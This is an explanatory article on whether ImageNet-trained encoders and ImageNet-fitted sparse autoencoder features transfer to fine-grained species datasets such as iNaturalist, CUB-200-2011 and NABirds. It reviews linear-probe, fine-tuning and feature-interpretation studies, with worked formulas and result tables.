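# Whether visual concepts learned on ImageNet transfer to fine-grained natural-world datasets

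## What is being transferred, and how far species photographs lie from ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition systems. The commonly used version, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, such as *ostrich*, *plate* and *scuba diver*. It comes from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, which has roughly 21,000 categories. "ImageNet" without a suffix means ImageNet-1K.

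Much of what people know about how vision models work internally also comes from ImageNet photographs. Researchers train a network on them, or run them through an existing one, and then search its internal numbers for ones that track a property a person can name, such as fur or wheels. Biologists would like to use the same tools on pictures of birds, fish and plants, where two species may differ only in the colour of a leg. Whether the ImageNet findings hold for these pictures depends on what is being transferred and how much the pictures differ from ImageNet's.

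### From a photograph to a named feature

An encoder is the trained network that turns an image into vectors of numbers. Most recent encoders are vision transformers. A typical one cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a vector of several hundred numbers, and sends the vectors through layers that mix information between patches. Any vector the network produces along the way is called an activation. Many encoders also have one extra vector for the whole image, and a classifier usually predicts the label from that vector.

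A feature is one direction or one unit in those activations, with a strength for each image or patch. A concept is a visual property that a person can recognise and name, such as "yellow legs". Someone guesses the link between the two by looking at the ten or twenty images where the feature is strongest, noticing yellow legs in most of them, and labelling the feature "yellow legs". If all of those images came from ImageNet, nobody yet knows what the feature responds to in other images.

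Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that they train on an encoder's activations once the encoder itself is finished. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, the dictionary. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers, the SAE first computes feature strengths $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

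$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per feature, usually several times more entries than $x$ has. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which lets a feature be fully off. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the features' directions in activation space, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

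where the left term punishes poor reconstruction and the right term, the sum of all strengths times a constant $\lambda$, punishes using many features at once. The training procedure keeps the columns of $W_{dec}$ at length one. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by making $z$ tiny and the columns huge.

A Top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each activation. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together. The first few hundred features must reconstruct $x$ as well as they can alone, as must the first few thousand, and so on. This pushes broad properties into the earlier features and finer ones into the later ones.

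The usual measure of fit is the normalised reconstruction error,

$$E = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation over the images under study. Zero is perfect, and one is no better than replacing every activation with the average. (Some papers divide by the squared length of $x_i$ instead, which gives smaller numbers.) A low value is weaker evidence than it looks. If the differences between two sparrows make up 2% of the variation in the activations, an SAE can lose every one of them and still score 0.02.

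The loss also shows why the choice of fitting images matters so much. Suppose that some property, say a rust-coloured tail, adds an amount $a$ along its own direction, at right angles to everything else, in a fraction $p$ of the images. Without a feature for it, the SAE pays $a^2$ in squared error on each of those images. With a dedicated feature of strength $z$ it pays $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$ (as long as $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$). Subtract that minimum from $a^2$, average over all images, and the saving comes to

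$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$$

Real activations are messier than this, but the factor $p$ is still important. A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, so it will tend to leave out a property that is rare in the fitting images in favor of a common one, even if the encoder represents the rare property clearly.

### The species datasets

iNaturalist is a website where naturalists post photographs of organisms and settle the identification among themselves. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, turned part of its archive into iNat2017, with 859,000 images in 5,089 categories, mostly species. Van Horn, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections*, followed with iNat2021, which has 2.7 million training images of 10,000 species and serves, along with the 164 yes-or-no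 tasks of its companion NeWT, as an accuracy benchmark. The category label in both iNaturalist sets records what the organism is. It does not record which part of the picture gives it away.

For labels of body parts and visual attributes, researchers turn to smaller collections. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) released the bird dataset CUB-200-2011 in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*. It has only 11,788 photographs of 200 species, but each is labelled with the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes. The technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, sorts those attributes into 28 groups, and belly colour alone has 15 options.

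NABirds has even finer categories. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) describes its 48,562 photographs of North American birds, each with 11 parts marked. Ornithologists split a species into separate categories wherever sex, age or plumage changes its appearance. Two hawk species become six categories this way, and the full dataset has 555 categories.

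FishVista contains tens of thousands of fish images, mostly of museum specimens. Its labels give the species and whether particular traits are present, and a subset of the images also has pixel-level labels for body parts such as fins.

### How much of this ImageNet already contains

ImageNet covers some animals quite extensively. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, counted 398 animal classes: 269 of wild animals, 127 of domestic breeds and 2 of extinct creatures. The iNat2017 paper by Van Horn and colleagues puts the fine-grained part at about 60 bird species and 120 dog breeds. But the experts Luccioni and Rolnick recruited found that only 25 of the 57 wild-bird classes name a single species, and the rest are groups such as *jay*, *kite* and *crane*.

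The table sets their counts (with percentages turned back into numbers of classes) against the species in iNat2021.

| Group | Wild classes in ImageNet | Of these, single species | Species in iNat2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 93 | 61 | 246 |
| Birds | 57 | 25 | 1,486 |
| Reptiles | 35 | 19 | 313 |
| Insects | 27 | 1 | 2,526 |
| Fish | 16 | 9 | 183 |
| Amphibians | 8 | 6 | 170 |

iNat2021 has fewer than three mammal species for each ImageNet mammal class, compared with 26 for birds and 94 for insects. Plants are the largest group in iNat2021, with 4,271 species, but ImageNet has almost no plants apart from fruit, vegetables and a few flowers. By contrast, about 12% of all ImageNet classes are dog breeds, which makes ImageNet itself a fine-grained dataset of dogs, so a result on dogs is poor evidence about beetles.

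Luccioni and Rolnick found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet's validation set are mislabelled. The rate is 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. In the European goldfinch class, 90% of the images are mislabelled, and most of those show the American goldfinch, a different species with a different pattern. Anyone who names a feature "European goldfinch" because it activates strongly on that class has probably named it after the wrong species.

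Some of the pictures in CUB-200-2011 are also in ImageNet. Wah and colleagues warn on the dataset's page that the CUB test set may overlap with the images used to train an ImageNet network. A feature's good performance on those shared photographs is not evidence that it transfers.

### In what sense the photographs are out-of-distribution

"Out-of-distribution" loosely describes images from a different source or set of categories than those used for training or fitting. Stricter definitions can disagree about the same photograph. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as out-of-distribution for ImageNet only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. A Sumatran orangutan does not qualify, because ImageNet has an *orangutan* class, but a northern elephant seal does, because it is not a member of the *sea lion* class. *OpenOOD v1.5*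 (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the term over pairs of image and label. A new distribution is out-of-distribution if practically all of its probability lies where the old one has practically none.

A photograph of a blue jay labeled "blue jay" shows an ImageNet object, a jay, so it is in-distribution by the standard of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' definition, read literally, puts it outside the distribution because ImageNet has no "blue jay" label. Both answers are reasonable, since identifying the bird as a blue jay is a new task on a familiar kind of image.

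A species dataset can differ from ImageNet both in the organisms it contains and in the conditions under which they were photographed. The organisms may belong to no ImageNet category, as with most plants. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term for this, semantic shift, and contrasts it with covariate shift, where the data appear under new conditions such as different weather, lighting or sensor noise. The change in conditions can be large for fish. Luccioni and Rolnick found people in 61.6% of the images across five ImageNet fish classes, including tench and sturgeon, typically holding up the catch. Photographs of museum specimens don't include an angler, so a feature that seemed to detect large fish on ImageNet could turn out to depend on hands.

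The remaining difference is that species labels are more specific than ImageNet's, and neither term quite fits it. The iNat2017 paper shows a two-spotted and a seven-spotted ladybird side by side. ImageNet has a class for ladybirds, so both pictures belong to a class that an ImageNet classifier was trained on, and the photographic conditions may be identical too. But training on ImageNet labels does not reward a network for counting spots. This is probably the most important difference for the transfer of concepts, and tests of whether a model detects unfamiliar inputs mostly do not measure it.

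iNaturalist nevertheless got its reputation as foreign to ImageNet from those tests. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, sampled 10,000 iNaturalist images from 110 plant classes that ImageNet lacks. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random ImageNet image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one (50% is guessing). The simplest detector, which scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability, reached 87.6% on the plants and 74.5% to 78.3% on their three sets of scenes and textures. Their own method reached 98.2% on the plants. Zhang and colleagues accordingly classify iNaturalist as "far", meaning easy to detect, and Lee and colleagues were still using it as a test set in 2026.

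All of this concerns a subset of iNaturalist whose labelled subjects are plants, with no birds, fish or insects, so the claim that "iNaturalist is out-of-distribution" applies to that subset. Other iNaturalist material is quite different. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets by eye and found ImageNet objects in 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images but in 57% of those from Species, another set drawn from the same website. The largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet has a *mushroom* class.

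*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared images of new categories with images of old categories in a changed style, at similar distances from ImageNet, and found that modern detectors react more strongly to the change of style. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer but lowered the picture in the familiarity ranking by 38.4% under one detector and 39.6% under another. A high detection score on plant photographs may therefore partly reflect how people photograph leaves, and it does not measure how many new concepts the plants require.

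### Encoder or dictionary

The phrase "ImageNet concepts" can refer to either of two set-ups, and many papers do not separate them. In the older one, the encoder itself was trained on ImageNet, usually to predict the 1,000 labels. This training does little to make the encoder distinguish two ladybird species that share a label. If a species concept is missing in this set-up, the activations may not contain the information, in which case no dictionary can recover it.

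In the newer set-up, the encoder learned from far more than ImageNet. CLIP trained on 400 million images with their captions. DINOv2 trained on 142 million images and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion, both without human labels. Only the dictionary comes from ImageNet. It is an SAE fitted to the finished encoder's activations on ImageNet photographs. A species concept can therefore also be missing because the ImageNet-fitted dictionary has no feature for it, even though the encoder represents the property. Fitting a new SAE on bird photographs (a target-fitted dictionary) to fix this takes little compute and leaves the encoder unchanged, whereas an encoder that does not represent the property needs more training.

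Whether an image is out-of-distribution therefore depends on which training data it is compared with. A photograph of an obscure warbler can be out-of-distribution for the dictionary but not for CLIP, whose web training data may include hundreds like it. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers are normally trained only on in-distribution images, but a footnote lists CLIP and DINOv2 as exceptions because they were trained on so much data.

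### Three claims about the same bird

The claim that ImageNet concepts transfer to birds could mean three things. The first is that the representation carries species information, so a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) can recover the species. The second is consistency, meaning that a given feature responds to the same visual property in both datasets. The third is coverage, meaning that the dictionary has a matching feature for most of the properties that matter in the new dataset. Each claim needs different evidence, but people very often cite success on the first as evidence for the other two.

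A convenient example uses CLIP as the encoder, an SAE fitted on ImageNet, and a new collection of jay photographs with species labels. The outcome described here is invented, but it is based on real counts.

A probe on the full activations names the species almost every time, so the representation carries the information. (It may not be reading plumage. If every Siberian jay sits in snow, snow will do.)

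Suppose a researcher calls a feature "jay" because its strongest ImageNet images all show jays. There are 49 species of jay, but Luccioni and Rolnick found that 62% of the ImageNet images in that class show just one, the blue jay. On the new photographs, the feature responds strongly to blue jays, weakly to the small barred blue patch on a Eurasian jay's wing, and not at all to the green jay or the grey Sichuan jay. "Blue feathers with black bars" now describes the feature better than "jay", which described it well on ImageNet. The feature computes the same function as before, but the property the researcher took it to represent did not carry over, and only the new photographs could reveal that.

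Coverage fails when a detail is too rare in ImageNet for the SAE to benefit from learning a feature for it. The Siberian jay has rust-coloured patches on its wings and tail, and its close relative the Sichuan jay does not. Van Horn and colleagues report about 1,300 training images for each ImageNet bird class in the NABirds paper. If the training images divide up like the validation images, the 48 other jays account for some 500 of them, or about ten each, which makes $p$ for a Siberian jay roughly eight in a million. At that rate, a feature for rust patches on a grey jay would barely reduce the SAE's loss, so the dictionary will most likely not contain one. A probe that uses only the dictionary's feature strengths could then easily confuse the two birds, while the reconstruction error would hardly change.

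## Classification accuracy on species after training on ImageNet

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from classification accuracy. A researcher takes an encoder trained on ImageNet, trains a classifier on labelled photographs of species, and counts how many new photographs it labels correctly. This tests whether the encoder's representation carries species information, but it does not measure consistency or coverage.

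### Two tests and a control

In a linear probe, the encoder stays frozen. The researcher runs every photograph through it and keeps the vector $x$ from the last layer before the classifier. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network that serves as the reference model in much of this work, $x$ has 2,048 numbers. Training then adjusts only a weight vector $w_s$ and an offset $b_s$ for each species $s$, which give the probability

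$$p(s \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_s \cdot x + b_s}}{\sum_t e^{w_t \cdot x + b_t}}$$

The choice between species A and species B depends only on the sign of $(w_A - w_B)\cdot x + (b_A - b_B)$, so the probe can distinguish them if they separate along some direction in activation space. That is useful to know before fitting an SAE, because the SAE also works on frozen activations. A low score is harder to interpret because the information may be absent or in a form that no linear classifier can use, or there may be too few labelled photographs to find the right direction.

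Fine-tuning starts from the same trained encoder but updates all of its weights. It usually gives higher accuracy, and someone building a bird app would probably use it. But it is a weaker test of what the encoder learned from ImageNet, because the network can also learn new features from the species photographs. It therefore needs a control, the same architecture trained on those photographs from random weights. If the control does equally well, training on ImageNet did not improve the final accuracy.

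### Better ImageNet networks, and the trouble with cars

In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues found evidence that a network's early layers are general and its later layers specific. They transferred layers of AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning in computer vision in 2012, between ImageNet's natural and man-made categories. As *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) summarises the results, freezing only the first layer did not reduce accuracy on the other set of categories, but freezing later layers reduced it substantially. People mostly look for nameable concepts in the later layers, so this was an early sign that such concepts might not transfer well, although animals differ from furniture much more than one bird differs from another.

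Kornblith and colleagues asked whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on other datasets. They trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet with identical settings and tested them on 12 other datasets. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. Three of the 12 datasets contain only images of organisms: Birdsnap (500 classes of birds), Oxford 102 Flowers, and Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds).

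"Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" converts each accuracy $p$ to log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, before averaging over 12 datasets, because a gain of one percentage point changes the odds more when accuracy is near 100%. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% multiplies them by 2.02. The correlation between these averages and ImageNet accuracy was 0.99 for linear probes, 0.96 for fine-tuning, and 0.55 for networks trained from random weights. Because the correlations use averages over all 12 datasets, they don't show how closely ImageNet accuracy tracks accuracy on birds or flowers alone.

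The 0.99 correlation also depends on training the networks with identical settings. With publicly available networks, the correlation for linear probes was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced this to four training settings, including label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Together, the four settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed transfer accuracy about as much as replacing the worst network with the best one. Two encoders with the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ a lot in what a probe recovers from them, so any finding about the features of an ImageNet network needs to specify which weights were used.

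ImageNet training helped least on two fine-grained datasets of vehicles. The best network on these, Inception v4, reached 93.3% on Stanford Cars after fine-tuning from ImageNet and 92.7% when trained from random weights. On aircraft models it reached 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more training photographs of cars than Stanford Cars does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into 10 classes, while Stanford Cars uses 196. Different car models therefore share an ImageNet label, as the two ladybirds do.

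Kornblith and colleagues concluded that ImageNet features do not transfer well to fine-grained tasks. This seems a bit strong, because the experiment shows only that several thousand labelled cars can make up for the lack of ImageNet training, not that the ImageNet features lacked the information needed for the task. Across their datasets, fine-tuning from ImageNet also got close to its final accuracy about 17 times faster than training from scratch.

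### Training on species instead of ImageNet

In the iNat2021 paper, Van Horn and colleagues ran the same control on organisms. With 50 training photographs for each of the 10,000 species, a ResNet-50 reached 65.4% accuracy when it started from ImageNet weights and 61.6% when it started from random weights. With the full training set, which averages 267 photographs per species, the accuracies were 76.0% and 74.6%, so the gap shrank from 3.8 to 1.4 percentage points.

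The network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on species reached 81.3% accuracy on insects and 80.0% on plants, but only 66.2% on birds and 59.0% on mammals. ImageNet has many mammals and hardly any plants, so a group's presence in ImageNet does not determine how accurately the network classifies it. Van Horn and colleagues suspect a bias in the photographs, since it may be easier to take a good close-up of an insect than of an amphibian, the group with the lowest accuracy.

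Their linear probes are more informative about the features learned on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes on frozen ResNet-50 encoders. The "no labels" columns use SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains the network to produce similar activations for two altered copies of one photograph (cropped or recoloured, for example) and dissimilar activations for different photographs.

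| Test dataset | ImageNet, labels | iNat2021, labels | ImageNet, no labels | iNat2021, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 65.0 | 86.2 | 44.5 | 36.5 |
| NABirds | 54.2 | 79.7 | 33.2 | 26.7 |
| Oxford 102 Flowers | 82.0 | 92.7 | 79.8 | 86.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | 89.0 | 52.2 | 58.7 | 39.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 47.9 | 16.1 | 42.5 | 25.2 |
| NeWT (average of 164 tasks) | 74.4 | 80.6 | 67.8 | 68.9 |

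Training on species labels instead of ImageNet labels cut the error on CUB from 35% to 14%, with the same architecture and the same kind of probe. A ResNet-50 can therefore represent much more of what separates bird species than it learns from ImageNet labels, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use. The gap may even be understated, because some CUB test pictures could be among ImageNet's training images. On dogs, species training did worse than ImageNet training by 37 points. ImageNet labels dogs by breed, while iNaturalist gives them all the same label. In both cases, the better features come from the dataset whose labels make the relevant distinctions.

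NeWT breaks this down further into tasks on which guessing gives 50%. On 102 tasks that involve distinguishing two similar-looking species, ImageNet features reached 72.5% and iNat2021 features 81.6%. On 14 tasks about an animal's age, the figures were 79.3% and 89.3%. But on seven tasks about a visible attribute, such as whether a deer is leucistic (abnormally pale), ImageNet features already reached 84.6%, and training on species added less than a point. These seven tasks come closest to testing for a nameable property, and ImageNet features do fairly well on them, though seven small tasks are limited evidence.

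When training without labels, iNat2021 gave worse features for birds than ImageNet, even though it has far more bird species. Van Horn and colleagues suggest this is because the birds are smaller in its photographs. The median bird fills about 40% of the picture in ImageNet but only about 7% in iNat2017, which should resemble iNat2021. Two random crops of a photograph with such a small bird may easily not both contain it, in which case the network would learn to match background such as leaves.

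### Moving away from ImageNet step by step

Datasets of birds, flowers and cars differ from ImageNet in many ways besides their categories, including who took the photographs and why. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020) tried to vary only the categories. Their benchmark, ImageNet-CoG, takes all its images from ImageNet-21K. They removed the 1,000 ImageNet classes, every category above those classes in the hierarchy (such as "cat", which is above the ImageNet class "tiger cat"), all categories of people, and any category with fewer than 782 images. After some further pruning, 5,146 categories remained.

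They ranked these by their closeness to ImageNet in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Let $p(c)$ be the share of all categories that lie under $c$, and let $IC(c) = -\log p(c)$, so that narrow categories get high values. The similarity of $a$ and $b$, whose lowest common ancestor is $m$, is

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2\,IC(m)}{IC(a) + IC(b)}$$

Suppose two species are at the bottom of the hierarchy, which has 20,000 categories. If their lowest common ancestor covers 40 categories, their similarity is $\log 500 / \log 20{,}000 = 0.63$. If it covers 4,000, the similarity drops to 0.16. Each unseen category is scored by its similarity to the nearest ImageNet class, and ranking the categories by score gives five levels of 1,000 categories, with Level 1 the closest to ImageNet.

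This measures closeness in a hierarchy of words, which may not reflect how hard species are to tell apart. A warbler species absent from ImageNet shares a fairly low ancestor in that hierarchy with ImageNet's songbirds, so it should rank as near. But telling it apart from another warbler could be harder than telling apart two categories that are both far from ImageNet. The levels also mix organisms with objects of every kind, so they measure transfer in general and give no separate score for species.

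Sariyildiz and colleagues trained linear probes on 31 frozen models, using datasets at several levels of distance from ImageNet. Each level is about as large as ImageNet, so the accuracies are comparable. Every model lost accuracy at every step away from ImageNet. The table shows the accuracies of five models in per cent.

| Encoder | How it was trained | ImageNet | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
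| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | ImageNet labels, with parts of images mixed together | 78.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet labels, small vision transformer | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | ImageNet without labels | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 400 million web images with text | 73.4 | 69.8 | 66.4 |

By Level 3, the plain ResNet-50's accuracy had fallen to 59.0%. The categories at more distant levels might simply be harder, so Sariyildiz and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each level and compared the probe with it. The probe fell further behind the fine-tuned network as the levels got more distant, which means the frozen features themselves were becoming less useful.

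Gains on ImageNet did not reliably carry over. CutMix added 2.5 points on ImageNet but lost 3.1 on Level 1 and 4.6 on Level 2. DeiT-S was almost four points ahead of the plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet and slightly behind it by Level 5. DINO went the other way, and it used the same photographs as the plain ResNet-50 without their labels. The narrowness of "ImageNet features" is thus partly a product of the 1,000 labels. (CLIP's results need more caution, since nobody can confirm that the "unseen" categories were missing from its web images.)

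This appears to contradict Van Horn and colleagues, who found that features learned without labels were usually worse than supervised ones on fine-grained data. Both studies tested SwAV, another self-supervised method. Its ImageNet features reached 63.1% on CUB, slightly below the supervised network's 65.0%, but 70.2% on Level 1, above the supervised network's 67.9%.

The number of labelled photographs may explain much of this. With only 32 training images per category, SwAV also loses on Level 1, by 54.5% to 56.7%. It is still slightly behind at 64 images and leads only at 128. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, including the test set. The flowers dataset is an exception, because it is also small but SwAV wins there by 87.7% to 82.0%. ImageNet has 59 bird classes but few flower classes, so its labels presumably helped the supervised network less on flowers. The best encoder for a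 rare species with a handful of photographs could easily differ from the best one on a large benchmark.

### Camera traps and diseased leaves

These test images all came from the web, whereas *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) used six datasets that experts had collected for a practical purpose. Two of them show organisms in ordinary photographs. Caltech Camera Traps-20 has photographs of 15 classes of animals, taken in the wild by automatic cameras, and Cassava Leaf Disease has photographs of healthy leaves and leaves with one of four diseases. The other four datasets contain retina scans, skin lesions, microscope images of proteins and satellite pictures.

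Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet at 56.5% ImageNet accuracy to EfficientNet B4 at 83.4%, and searched for the best training settings for each. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new dataset was only 0.17 for camera traps and 0.12 for cassava. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.11 and 0.02, so ten extra points on ImageNet came with about one extra point on camera traps and a fifth of a point on cassava.

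| Network | ImageNet | Camera traps | Cassava |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 63.6 | 82.6 |
| VGG-16 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 87.8 |
| ConvNext-tiny | 82.5 | 78.5 | 88.9 |
| EfficientNet B4 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 88.4 |

VGG-16, designed in 2014, beats EfficientNet B4 on both datasets. On cassava, accuracy above 89% is possible even with some leaves mislabelled. The winners of the public competition on this dataset reached 91.3% on its hidden test set by combining several networks, which individually got 88.8% to 89.5%. There was therefore some room for improvement on cassava, but networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not produce better results.

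Some of the conflict with the 0.96 correlation is statistical. Kornblith and colleagues correlated averages over 12 datasets, which reduces the noise from each one. Fang and colleagues report each dataset separately, and their lowest correlations leave out the weakest networks, such as AlexNet, which does worse on every dataset. When they include all 19 networks, ImageNet accuracy explains about 56% of the variation in accuracy on camera traps and 55% on cassava, equivalent to correlations of around 0.75.

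The rest of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of datasets. All 12 of the earlier datasets came mainly from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much as ImageNet did. Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of them, CIFAR-10, with their own training procedure and again found a strong correlation, so the training procedure doesn't explain the difference. Neither does a small number of classes, since CIFAR-10 has only ten, or the size of the training sets, which is similar in the two studies.

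To check whether the practical datasets are also further from ImageNet, they computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the mean and spread of a network's activations on two sets of images. Birdsnap is at 94, camera traps at 163 and cassava at 179. But the measure doesn't separate the two groups cleanly, because the aircraft dataset from the web is at 183, further away than every practical dataset except the retina scans, skin lesions and protein images. The network that produces the activations was also trained on ImageNet, so differences that ImageNet features miss will hardly affect the distance.

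In species classification, the source of the photographs seems to matter as much as the organism. Results on web photographs of birds predict results on other web photographs of birds reasonably well, but are less useful for predicting results on the museum specimens in FishVista, where the lighting, pose and condition of the fish differ from those in photographs posted online.

### General encoders and encoders trained on organisms

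The 21-point advantage of species training on CUB comes from comparing two ResNet-50s. DINOv3 was trained on over a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains, and organism-specific encoders have also grown. BioCLIP 2, for example, uses CLIP's image-text matching method on photographs of organisms paired with their taxonomic names.

Training on more general data helps on animals, though by varying amounts. Fang and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet or on CLIP's web images. With CLIP's data, a mid-sized vision transformer's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.8% on camera traps and from 86.6% to 87.8% on cassava. The gains for a ResNet-50 were half a point or less. The largest CLIP model reached 83.2% on camera traps, well above every ImageNet network, but it was also much larger and used bigger images, so its lead can't be attributed to the web data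 alone.

These results are not enough to rank DINOv3 against BioCLIP 2. The CUB result makes it plausible that species-level labels still help, because general training does not specifically require an encoder to separate two sparrow species. However, training on a large enough collection of web photographs may provide some of the same benefit. A fair comparison would test both encoders with the same probe on the same species and check for overlap with the training images. That check is especially important for organism encoders, since iNaturalist is a source of benchmarks and an obvious source of training photographs. Van Horn and colleagues' results on dogs and cars are a reason to include some tasks outside taxonomy too, as a specialised encoder may have lost distinctions that its labels did not require.

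### What a correct label leaves open

A probe can identify the right species without using the organism itself. Van Horn and colleagues trained a separate network whose only input was each photograph's location. Combining its output with the image classifier's raised accuracy on iNat2021 from 76.0% to 80.0%. Location therefore helps predict species, and a photograph often contains clues to location, such as vegetation or soil colour. Half of the birds fill less than 7% of the picture, which leaves plenty of room for such clues.

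ImageNet features carry information about surroundings. On NeWT's eight context tasks, such as identifying whether a hummingbird is feeding at a flower, they reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the encoder trained on iNat2021 labels. Some iNaturalist photographs show only evidence of a species, such as a footprint, a nest or beaver marks on a tree, and are labeled with that species.

Camera traps make the problem worse because the camera doesn't move. Fang and colleagues tested only on images from the locations where the training images came from, so a network could learn to associate a certain clearing with raccoons. Every frame in a triggered sequence gets the same label, so some frames are labeled with an animal that isn't visible. A network can classify those frames correctly only from the scene or by luck. The dataset also has a test set from new locations, which would be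 a better check on whether networks rely on the location.

Removing the background would still leave the question of which concepts the probe uses. Suppose that $n$ independent features each differ between two sparrows by a small amount, $\delta$ standard deviations on average. If the features vary normally and the two species are equally common, the best linear probe is correct with probability

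$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.2$, one feature alone gives 54%, hardly better than guessing. A hundred of them give 84%, and four hundred give 98%. Real features are correlated, so the gain would be smaller in practice, but a ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers for the probe to draw on. A person looking at the strongest images for any one of these features would see no difference between the two sparrows, even though the probe almost never confuses them.

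## Following ImageNet-fitted features into other datasets and switching them off

A probe's accuracy does not reveal what any single feature responds to, so researchers have to examine individual features on new photographs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fitted an SAE called PatchSAE on ImageNet and examined its features on other datasets. They also switched features off to see which ones the model's predictions depend on. They concluded that the features stay interpretable on the new images, but this claim about consistency rests mostly on people looking at pictures.

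### From a feature to a handful of photographs

PatchSAE is an SAE fitted on ImageNet to the activations of CLIP ViT-B/16, whose 12-layer image encoder was trained on much broader data. Lim and colleagues took all 197 vectors (196 for the patches and one for the whole image) from the output of the 11th layer. Each vector has 768 numbers, and the SAE has 64 times as many features (49,152). Only about 149 of them are active on an average vector.

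The layer an SAE is fitted on affects the kind of features it learns. Lim and colleagues also fitted SAEs on layers 2, 5 and 8 and compared them on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest features in layer 11 responded to the bridge as an object, while those in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. Those in layer 2 were hard to interpret. The transfer results therefore concern late, object-like features.

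To find out what a feature stands for, they collected its reference images:

1. Run every photograph in a dataset through the encoder and the SAE. This gives feature $s$ a strength $h_{ij}[s]$ on patch $j$ of photograph $i$.
2. Combine those strengths into one score for each photograph.
3. Keep the few photographs with the highest scores (the figures show four).
4. Look at them, with the patches where the feature is active highlighted, and name what they have in common.

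The second step matters more than it seems to. The main text defines the score as the number of patches on which the strength exceeds a small threshold, 0.2:

$$a_i[s] = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big(h_{ij}[s] > 0.2\big)$$

A figure caption describes the average strength over the patches instead. Both versions favour things that fill a lot of the picture. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on a yellow leg, which covers two patches, and strength 0.3 on yellow sand, which covers 60. Counting patches ranks the sand photograph first, by 60 to 2, and so does averaging, by 0.092 to 0.051. Only ranking by the single strongest patch would put the leg first. For species that differ in small details, this bias alone could easily make a gallery show the wrong property.

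Lim and colleagues also computed some statistics for each feature: how often it is active, how strong it is on average when it is active, and its label entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the feature's total strength that comes from images of class $c$. If all the reference images belong to one class, $H$ is zero. If four classes share the strength equally, it is $\log 4 = 1.39$. Among the interpretable features, those with low entropy tended to represent a specific class, and those with high entropy a style that many classes share. Even an entropy of zero leaves room for error. Because most of ImageNet's jays are blue jays, it would not separate a feature for jays from one for barred blue feathers.

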